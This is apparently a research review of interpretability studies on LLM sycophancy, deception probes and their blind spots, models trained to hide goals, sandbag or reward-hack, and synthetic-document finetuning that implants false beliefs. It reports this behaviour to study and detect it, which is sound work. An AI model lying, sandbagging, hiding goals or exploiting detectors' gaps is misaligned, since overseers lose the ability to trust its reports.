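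The best evidence for an override comes from pushback that doesn't suggest another answer, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Only four of the ten most important early heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion. Several of the others encoded the right answer after the pushback, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. But the experiment included only questions the model had first answered correctly, so the heads may instead suppress the model's previous answer, whether or not it is correct. Repeating the test on questions the model first answered incorrectly would distinguish these explanations.

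### Signals that the user is wrong

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) makes the strongest case that models detect the user's mistake. In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey measured how much each attention head's output differed between prompts with false and true user claims, then repeated the comparison with false and true statements that came without a user's opinion. The heads whose output differed most were largely the same in both cases, with a median overlap of 67%.

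These heads help a model resist false claims. When Pandey turned off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements barely changed (69% before, 70% after). Accuracy also held steady in Qwen3-8B, but at 50%, the score expected from guessing on a balanced true-or-false test.

Pandey concludes that models detect the error and agree anyway. The comparison doesn't quite show this, because it groups prompts by whether the claim was false, not by whether the model agreed with it. Gemma-2-2B agreed with only 28% of the false claims, so the signal could come mainly from the cases in which it didn't agree. The updating account also predicts a signal of this kind, because a model can't weigh a claim against what it has learned without detecting that the two conflict.

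*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared agreement with false claims, such as 18 − 12 = 5, to agreement with true ones, using only questions that the model could answer. In Qwen3-30B's early layers, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07, and in layers 20 to 30 the hidden states separated the two kinds with an AUROC above 0.97.

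This looks like the internal conflict that the override account predicts, but the researchers must have supplied the sycophantic responses, because the unmodified model almost never agreed with false claims on these easy questions. The result shows that the model's hidden states distinguish a false equation from a true one when both are in the text. It doesn't show that they do so when the model generates a sycophantic answer itself. Adding the direction to the hidden state raised the rate of sycophantic agreement by about 17 percentage points, averaged over layers, and left agreement with true claims nearly unchanged.

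The results differ for answers that a model changed under pressure. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a biography of an expert user and that user's preferred answer. Probes trained on other true and false statements, including definitions, empirical facts and logic, barely separated cases where the model switched to the user's answer from cases where it kept its own, with AUROCs of about 0.55. A probe trained on the sycophancy data scored above 0.95.

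The hidden states therefore contain a signal of sycophancy, but it differs from the usual signal of a false statement. The model may have come to represent the user's answer as true, which would explain the difference, or it may represent the falsehood in some other form. The successful probe may only detect that the answer changed. Post-training seems to have increased the difference between the two signals. Probes trained on four kinds of statement had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version.

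### The same claim from other sources

If models treat a user's claim as evidence, they should also respond to the same claim from other sources, and respond more strongly when the source seems reliable. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested this on two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). The researchers added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option to MMLU-Pro questions that the models answered correctly.

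Credible sources such as textbooks and experts changed the models' answers far more often than the user did. A source also had more influence when the prompt described it as more accurate in the past. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's option. The user still had more influence than a neutral third party. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in smaller models, which were influenced more by opinions phrased as "I believe" than as "they believe".

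The two studies found different effects of expertise. In the seven smaller models, whether users said they were beginners or experts made almost no difference. Those models are older, and a user's self-description may influence a model less than a report of what a professor says. But a model that gives an expert's claim and a beginner's claim the same weight is not weighing evidence in any useful sense, however coherent its computation is.

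Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models agree with users to please them. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. The models understood the instructions, since they passed comprehension checks and a side task in which the best choice depended on who would see the response.

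This is good evidence that the models don't tailor their answers to the audience, but weaker evidence against a trained habit of agreeing, which could persist without an audience. Both versions of the prompt also said that the score depended only on factual correctness, which reduces the incentive to please the user.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether sycophancy and useful updating go together by adding questions that the models first got wrong, each paired with a claim for the right answer. These questions made up half the set. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and a credible source's position 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it also rejected most of the claims from credible sources, many of which were correct.

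Sonnet 5 may even be better than Opus 5 at telling a credible source from a user. Replacing the user with a credible source multiplied the odds of adoption by about 14 for Sonnet 5 and only 1.4 for Opus 5. The Sonnet 5 figure is rough because a change of one percentage point near 98% alters it greatly.

Attempts to reduce sycophancy also made the models less willing to follow credible sources, even when the system prompt warned only against deferring to the user. The drop in deference to users and the drop in following credible sources had a correlation of 0.87 for the four frontier models and 0.90 for two open models, for which the researchers also tried adding a steering direction to the hidden state. The exact values are unreliable with so few models and methods, but both correlations are positive.

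### Setting a thousand weights to zero

Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 sycophantic responses from each model and scored every weight $w$ by how much less likely those responses should become without it:

$$S(w) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on a sycophantic response, which rises as the response becomes less likely. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and general instructions. Among the rest, they set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights to zero, or about one weight in ten million. None of the examples used to choose these weights contained a claim from a source other than the user.

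On new questions with the same wording, sycophancy fell from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen. Zeroing random weights of similar size and location changed these rates by at most half a point. Sycophancy also fell under other kinds of pressure. When users argued for their wrong answer, Llama's rate fell from 89.7% to 55.4%. Scores on tests of reading, knowledge and coding dropped by less than four points.

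The model also updated less on claims from reliable sources. The table shows how much a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it supported, before and after the change.

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source endorses a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User endorses the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
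| Reliable source endorses the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the intervention reduced the effect of users' false claims by 35% and the effect of corrections from reliable sources by 53%. It therefore damaged useful updating more than it reduced sycophancy. In Qwen, the reductions were 42% and 25% respectively, so the two behaviours may be easier to separate in some models than in others.

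Both models also seem to update far too much. Suppose a source is right 90% of the time on four-option questions and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. By Bayes' theorem, its endorsement of an answer should multiply that answer's odds by 27, which adds 3.3 to the log-odds. A bare "I believe" from the user added 5.59 in Llama and 16.37 in Qwen. Llama also hardly distinguished between the user and a reliable source.

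Shapira and colleagues also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. This recovered 39% of the sycophancy weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen. Repeating the original selection with fresh sycophancy examples recovered 85% and 70%, and a selection based on factual recall recovered about 1%. The overlap for reliable sources is much too large to be chance, but less than half of what a fully shared mechanism should produce. The remaining weights may be specific to users or to the wording of the prompts.

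The shared weights may also do something simpler than weigh evidence, such as direct attention to any option the prompt singles out. Prompts that mention an option without endorsing it would test this.

### Warranted and unwarranted updates

A useful detector of sycophancy would have to distinguish warranted updates from unwarranted ones. Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available when the model answers, not by whether the new answer is correct. By this standard, believing a misprint in a reputable textbook is warranted, but accepting a stranger's unsupported guess is unwarranted even if the guess is right.

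No internal signal in these experiments has been shown to make this distinction. The early heads encode what the user said, but nobody has tested whether their activity depends on how well the user supported it. The signals that Pandey and Vennemeyer and colleagues found track whether the claim is true, so they might flag a model that reasonably trusted the misprint and pass one that accepted a lucky guess. The sycophancy probe in the 70-billion-parameter Llama separates changed answers from unchanged ones, but a model may also change its answer because of good evidence.

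Even a probe that detects when a model gives in to false suggestions is hard to use across situations. Shapira and colleagues trained one on simple statements of opinion, and it had an AUROC of 1.00 on new questions with the same wording. The AUROC fell to 0.79 when users challenged an answer the model had already given, and to 0.75 when they argued for their own answer. In both cases, accuracy at the original threshold was 51% to 52%, about the same as guessing. The probe still ranked responses fairly well, but anyone using it to flag these responses would have to reset the threshold for each new kind of pressure.

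A direct test would give the model true and false claims, each with and without good evidence, on questions where it starts out equally confident. A signal that measures whether an answer is justified should track the evidence in all four cases. A simpler check, which requires no access to the model's internals, is to ask the question again without the claim. If the answer changes, the claim caused the change, and the user can then consider whether it was a good reason to change the answer.

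## Deliberately false answers

Most research on deception counts a statement as a lie if the model makes it while representing it as false. A lie can therefore be true if the model's belief is wrong, as Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) note in *Telling FIBS*. Usually, though, a lying model has the right answer and competently produces a wrong one, so the output can be false without any failure in the computation.

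From the outside, a lie can look much like role-play, sandbagging or an honest error:

- *Lying.* Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a Qwen model to treat its user as female. It used feminine word endings when translating the user's sentences into French, but when the user asked about this directly, it replied that it had no information about their gender.
- *Role-play.* Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, told a model that it was a conspiracy theorist, and it answered that the government had faked the Moon landing. The statement is false, but an actor who delivers such a line isn't lying to the audience.
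- *Sandbagging* means deliberately doing worse than one can. Another of Cooney and colleagues' models does badly on mathematics questions in English but performs normally in any other language.
- *Honest error.* Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a model that is wrong about an event because its training text ends too early. It represents its answer as true, so there is no lie to detect.

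### Is a lie internally coherent?

A lie seems incoherent because the model represents one thing and outputs another. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) looked for this conflict in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* by asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to label statements as true or false, either honestly or deceptively. Its accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% to 10% under the deceptive instruction, so it mostly reversed its answers. Probes on the middle layers could predict the model's answer in both cases. Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal remains and that later layers select the opposite word.

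The experiment doesn't establish that the model held a belief that conflicted with its answer, because it used a separately trained probe for each instruction. The probe for the deceptive instruction may have detected the planned answer instead. The hidden states also changed most around layers 10 to 15 of 32, which is early for the model to be overriding a belief.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) compares lies with errors that have the same wording. One GPT-2 model learned to answer simple questions correctly, except after a trigger word, and another learned only the wrong answers. In the smallest version, the logit lens's top token changed more often across the upper layers during lies than during the second model's errors, and this difference separated the two with an AUROC of 0.97. Layer agreement was therefore lower for lies, as the conflict view predicts. But the experiment used only a few dozen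 facts, and only the lies had the trigger word in their prompts, so the trigger itself may have caused the difference.

By contrast, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, found that lying was an organized process. When they told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about the capital of Australia, the logit lens showed "Sydney" and "Melbourne" at the formatting tokens between the question and the reply, before the model had written anything. Information about the subject and the instruction to lie reached these tokens around layers 10 to 12, and the result reached the last token around layer 13. Turning off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to the rate of ordinary errors.

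The two views are compatible because none of the five kinds of coherence directly measures the conflict in a lie, which is between what the model represents and what it outputs. A model can lie with high certainty, give the same lie in every sample, and still have consistent beliefs, since it need not believe the statement it outputs. A lie can therefore pass every coherence check, so researchers have trained probes to detect lying itself.

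### How deception probes are trained

The standard method comes from work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in early 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe it in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*:

1. Take a simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and present it as the model's own response.
2. Put an instruction before it, either to pretend to be an honest person or to pretend to be a deceptive one.
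3. Save one layer's hidden state at each token of the response, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe can't see whether the statement turns out to be true.
4. Train a logistic regression to predict which instruction came first.

When tested on a new response of $T$ tokens, the probe averages its scores:

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(w\cdot h_t + b)$$

The response is the same under both instructions, so the probe learns how an instruction to deceive changes the hidden states rather than what distinguishes a lie from a true statement.

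The original probe still did well on more realistic deception. In one test, a model playing a stock trader acts on an illegal tip and then has to explain the trade to its manager. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on this test and on a test of sandbagging. The original paper also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flags 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. Later studies found that the probe also flagged fiction and harmless role-play.

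Other detectors use follow-up questions after the model answers. Cooney and colleagues ask the model "did you lie in the last message?" and apply their Did-You-Lie probe to the hidden state at its "yes" or "no". An older method uses 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.

### Different lies need different probes

The main benchmark is Liars' Bench (2025), which contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models in seven datasets. It defines a model's belief as what the model consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie. Probes trained on pairs of instructions performed near chance on most of these datasets at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

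In a follow-up study, *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained several kinds of probe on a separate collection of fabrications, exaggerations and omissions. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at two depths in the network. The last column shows results for a probe trained on other examples from the same dataset.

| Lie | 20% depth | 66% depth | Same dataset, 66% depth |
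|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means the probe usually rated lies as more honest than honest answers. Reversing its scores would give 0.87, but nobody would know to reverse them without labelled lies of this kind. More complex probes didn't reliably help. No single type of lie was the best training data for every dataset, and training on all three types together was never best.

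Natarajan and colleagues found similar variation among ten datasets. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of layer explained 2.7%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

They then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Across ten datasets, the original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement gave 0.721. Using the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. This figure is optimistic because they chose each probe after seeing the test results, but experiments with synthetic data suggest that matching the probe to the kind of deception can work when that kind is known in advance. One dataset came from MASK, a benchmark that gives models incentives to lie. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure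 raised the AUROC on that dataset from 0.374 to 0.697.

Smith and colleagues point out that a detector can generalize only if the lies it must detect share some internal mechanism, which isn't guaranteed. Their extreme example is a model that is just a table of stored answers. Some of the answers might be lies, but nothing in the table's structure would distinguish them from the other answers.

### Probes that follow instructions instead of truth

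Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on role-play. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, pairing correct answers from the default assistant with false ones from 15 personas, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They count a persona's false answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, because users see the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a part.

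In their first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognizing the persona prompt. The second test placed both answers after the persona prompt. A third test set truth against following instructions. For example, it asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)" with "[11]". These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe's training data | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against instructions |
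|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts under honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Most of the earlier probes evidently scored obedient answers as honest. This could also explain the reversed scores on hazardous questions, because a model that denies having dangerous knowledge may be following its safety training. Von Klinski and colleagues did not test this explanation.

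The new probe was trained on true and false statements, and on questions where the system prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly. Its perfect score on the third test is therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. Its scores of at least 0.90 on both persona tests, across all three models, are more impressive. But the researchers kept only questions that the default assistant answered correctly, so every honest answer in the data was correct and every lie was false. A probe that recognizes well-known facts would score just as well, and it might not detect a false denial about the user's gender.

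### Models trained to hide a goal

A model that lies because a prompt told it to may differ internally from one that learned to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to lie, using Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The hidden behaviours included inventing citations about AI safety and promoting the model over its competitors. To verify that a model held the belief it denied, they kept only responses whose chain of thought included that belief. They also tested some of the models on new tasks, where the gender models acted on their belief in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6.

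The next table compares lies that models were prompted to tell with lies that came from training. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly labeled honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
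| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction-pair probe could still partly rank lies against honest answers, but its threshold no longer separated the two. A language model that read the chain of thought had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. Cooney and colleagues attribute part of this accuracy to how they selected examples, since they required the reasoning to reveal the answering model's belief.

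Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on the same kind of model. They trained probes on FIBS, a set of 163,016 transcripts. Half of these contain a false statement, typically one that contradicts something earlier in the conversation. The strongest probes read six layers and many tokens. The researchers tested them on eight models based on Qwen 3.6 27B, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Each model lied by denying its hidden goal, and also truthfully denied having other goals. The researchers removed the chain of thought, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores after "Yes" and "No".

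The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models, and 0.63 for the mathematics sandbagger. In one comparison, one model truthfully denied having a goal and another falsely denied having the same goal. The probe separated their denials with an AUROC of 0.995, which is good evidence that it used more than the wording.

But the hidden states may not have been necessary. A simple comparison of the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying a lie achieved a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also changed the training data, the probe's design and the scoring at once, so it isn't clear which change improved on the earlier results.

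They suggest that the sandbagger scored low because the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone asks. After they put an example of its sandbagging in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. The explanation is plausible because the denials had originally followed reasoning that a monitor classified as deceptive, and they ran the probe on the denials without that reasoning. However, if researchers explain every missed lie as a missing belief, no result can count against the probe. They need evidence, independent of the probe, that the model holds the belief.

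### The same denial with and without knowledge

Denials of knowledge are a useful test because a model can use exactly the same words whether it is lying or honest. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, found that 125 of Llama 3.3 70B's 139 lies about hazardous knowledge were denials. Detecting lies by checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916 without using hidden states, so a high score on this dataset can come from wording alone.

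They built two detectors without using labelled lies. The *persona direction* is the difference between average hidden states when the model plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. The *knowledge direction* compares questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, such as unrecorded details of real places. Every question has the same scripted denial after it:

$$v_{\text{know}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{can answer}} - \bar{h}_{\text{nobody can answer}}$$

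This direction comes closer than other deception probes to measuring the conflict in a lie, because it indicates whether a model that says "I do not know" has the answer. It is still imperfect, because the two sets of questions differ enough in topic and form that a classifier given only their text could tell them apart 95% of the time.

To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared replies that all read "I do not know the answer." In Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. The three main persona directions separated lies from honest replies no better than random directions did in Llama and Qwen. They reached only the upper edge of the random range in Gemma, and one clearly exceeded that range in Mistral. The knowledge direction separated the two kinds of reply in two of the four models and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth.

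On three of the four models, the persona direction generalized better across different kinds of lie than probes trained on one dataset did. But at thresholds that flag 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors tested caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

### Establishing what a model believes

All of these results depend on correctly labeling which responses are lies. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers can't yet do this confidently because of three problems, especially for *strategic deception*, where a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

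Deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without intending to, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned a response to the name, without aiming to mislead her. Showing that a behaviour is strategic requires evidence that it would change if the target's beliefs changed.

A model may also give a false answer because it is role-playing. One MASK prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the US president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but its reply included stage directions such as snapping to attention, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher.

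Finally, a prompt may change the belief itself. After a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it was hard to talk out of that identity. After MASK prompts, however, a request to stop role-playing almost always got it to describe itself as Gemini again. If the system prompt changed what the model represents about itself, its claim to be Qwen is an honest mistake. False beliefs can also come from training.

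Smith and colleagues trace these problems to the way people infer beliefs. An observer who knows an animal's goals can infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's goals are uncertain as well as its beliefs, and its only actions in a conversation are more statements.

Some researchers therefore look for statements that a model represents as false, whatever its intentions. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three grounds for saying that a model believes something: clear evidence in the conversation, the answer it gives once any pressure is gone, or training in which it had to learn the belief to succeed. But a model's beliefs can change with the context. One of their models promoted a fictional company to business customers and hid this goal. The probe detected its denials to those customers with an AUROC of 0.997, but its denials to users of the free version with an AUROC of 0.75.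 Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users may not believe it has the goal.

Chain of thought can help label lies more clearly, as in the work by Cooney and colleagues, but their method is circular because verifying a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. The test set can therefore contain only lies that some method already detects. Smith and colleagues add that a detector validated on such data may respond to written plans to deceive and miss deception that never appears in the model's reasoning.

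Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful task alongside their assigned one. Labels were more reliable in this test because a judge could label each step by what the agent did, without deciding what it believed. The best probe detected the harmful activity with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. But these agents were following instructions, so the test provides little evidence about deception that a model adopts for its own ends.

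Cooney and colleagues reply that the difficulty matters less for modest uses, such as helping auditors decide what to investigate. A detector can do that even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. Claims such as "this model has no hidden goal, with 95% probability" need much stronger evidence. Suppose 1% of a model's denials are lies, and a detector flags 47% of the lies and 1% of the honest denials. About a third of the flagged denials would be lies, so they would be worth checking. But about 0.5% of the unflagged denials would still be lies, compared with 1% of all denials.

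## False beliefs implanted by training

When a model gives a false answer, researchers usually have to infer whether it represents that answer as true. They have more control if they choose a falsehood, train a model to believe it and then look for signs of the error. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 claims. If the training works, a model that repeats one of these claims is honest but wrong. The relevant kind of coherence is mainly statement consistency, which in this case means whether the model's answers to related questions fit the falsehood.

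### Synthetic document finetuning

Their main method, *synthetic document finetuning*, has four steps:

1. Researchers describe a fictional world in which the claim is true, with supporting background and consequences. If gravity follows a different law, for example, the description can settle whether a year still has the same length.
2. A language model proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then thinks of ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
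3. Researchers put a marker at the start of each document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web texts. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. They train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to predict this text, much as in pretraining. Most experiments implant one claim at a time.

Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the description learned to give the false answer to direct questions. Using many kinds of document hardly changed those answers, but it made models much better at applying the claim to related topics.

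Warning in the training documents that a claim is false does little to stop models from believing it. Slocum and colleagues labeled each document as synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, but this weakened only the least plausible beliefs. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) also found that models come to believe a claim when trained on documents that flag it as false. Training on conversations with an instruction to pretend that the claim was true did prevent belief. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model then learns the claim as part of a role.

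### A cake at 450°F

One of the 24 claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A direct question shows whether the model can repeat the claim. Asking for smart-oven code tests whether it uses the claim in a practical task. Slocum and colleagues also ask the model to estimate bakeries' equipment maintenance budgets, which depend on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. In their published example, the trained model used the false temperature in its estimate.

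Longer reasoning did not reliably correct the false belief. The researchers implanted the same claim in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. In one response, it wrote that 350°F was common advice but still answered 450°F after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Across six claims, models reversed their initial position during reasoning in at most about 10% of cases, and some of those reversals were from true to false.

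### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define *belief depth* as how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They test whether the model uses the claim in related tasks (generality), maintains it when challenged (robustness) and represents it in its hidden states similarly to genuine facts (internal representation). They sort the claims into four levels of plausibility, based partly on the model's cutoff, the date when its training text ends.

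| Level | Number of claims | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Specialist knowledge |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Reports of the event |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024 | None |

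They compared document training with prompting and direct editing. For prompting, they tried 20 persuasive system prompts per claim and kept the best. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer about a subject, such as "450°F" instead of "350°F".

Direct editing with AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout. It often implanted one part of a claim without its consequences, but AlphaEdit is designed for single facts, and these claims were detailed stories. Prompting and training on documents both produced beliefs that generalized well, except that models applied egregiously false claims less reliably in practical tasks.

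False beliefs implanted by training on documents were more robust than those implanted by prompting. In one test, the researchers told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. The prompted model correctly answered that Kansas voters had rejected the amendment, but the model trained on documents still said the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. Most implanted beliefs also persisted through a four-turn debate with another model.

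Pointing out a contradiction with other facts rarely changed the trained models' answers, which often called the issue "nuanced" and kept both claims. A search result with the true account substantially reduced belief in the false claim, but one with the false account was about as persuasive to the original model for most kinds of claim. The correction therefore worked because models defer to authoritative text, and its success doesn't show that they recovered the truth from their own knowledge.

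Implanted beliefs were most fragile when the claims were egregiously false. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a passage that contained it. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in success between claims on most measures. Implanting therefore works best when the falsehood already fits what the model has learned. Among open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models were no more resistant.

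### What truth probes detect

For the third test, Slocum and colleagues trained a *truth probe* on 200 simple statements about how to categorize real things, such as whether an airline is a company. They applied it to answers about the implanted claims and counted a success only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the fact it replaced as false. Document training achieved this for most questions, except those about egregious claims. The probe would therefore mislead someone who relied on it to check many of the implanted claims.

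However, prompting also reversed the probe's classifications, even though prompted models soon abandoned the claims under pressure. The reversal alone is weak evidence of belief. The probe may instead respond to whichever answer the context calls for, as many deception probes do. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that probes trained only on compliant answers can't distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer, so researchers need test cases where the two differ. This explanation fits prompting better than document training, where the context contains no instruction when the probe reads the hidden state.

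In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on implanted claims. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics without implants. They trained each probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. These *adversarial probes* detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all of the after-cutoff claims and three of the five before-cutoff claims.

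This shows that most implanted falsehoods leave a detectable trace, but not that the model disbelieves them. The synthetic documents contain unusually many words that express surprise, and the probe seems to rely partly on how normal or unexpected a statement is. It also responds to features linked to hypothetical scenarios. Including true implants reduces but doesn't remove the risk that the probe only detects synthetic text. Training such a probe also requires a set of implanted falsehoods with known labels.

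The failures on claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff are unsurprising, because the model had never learned what really happened. One of them may not be a failure, because the paper's list of false claims includes attacks on two Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, which did take place. If the training documents described the attacks as they happened, a probe that classified the claim as true was right.

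### Consistent answers with a different effect on later training

A model can also pass tests of belief depth even when the belief doesn't have the expected effect on later training. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in a test instead of solving the task. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then approved of reward hacking when asked about it directly, in related tasks and debates, and when judging its own outputs.

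The researchers next rewarded the model for passing incorrect tests on 103 coding problems, which taught it to cheat. Models that learn this can start to misbehave more broadly, for example by blackmailing people. Telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable prevents this, but using the documents to make it believe the same thing did not. Misalignment scores were higher with the documents (0.37 to 0.55) than without them (0.25 to 0.36).

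Jose and Stastny suggest that document training forms new associations more easily than it overrides old ones. Consistent with this, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did lead models to adopt those views after the models learned to cheat. The failure concerns a value judgment, so it may not apply to beliefs about cakes. But it shows that a model can answer consistently across many tests while the associations that shape its later learning still differ from what those answers suggest.

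Smith and colleagues note that researchers who implant a false claim know that it is false, but they have to test whether the model believes it with the same uncertain methods they would use for any other belief.

### False facts placed in the prompt

Document training needs a new training run for each claim or set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any claim placed in a special tag in its system prompt. Each training document followed a tag containing the claim it supported. They then put new claims in the tag. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim without citing the prompt as the source, even in its chain of thought.

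For Qwen3-8B, the belief rate on simple questions about new claims was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. In one example, the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked how old Apple was, the model subtracted 1995 from 2023 and answered 28. When asked to reconcile the same claim with records that Apple began in Cupertino in 1976, a version of OLMo-2-7B made its account more coherent by inventing a 2006 rebranding that had supposedly confused people.

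When users argued against them, these beliefs were weaker than those from separate document training. The method also worked less well in Qwen3.6-27B, which often acted on the claim but usually cited the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger added a stage that rewarded models for using claims without citing the tag. This raised belief rates on several tests, but it trained the model directly on the measure of success, so the model may just have learned not to mention the tag.

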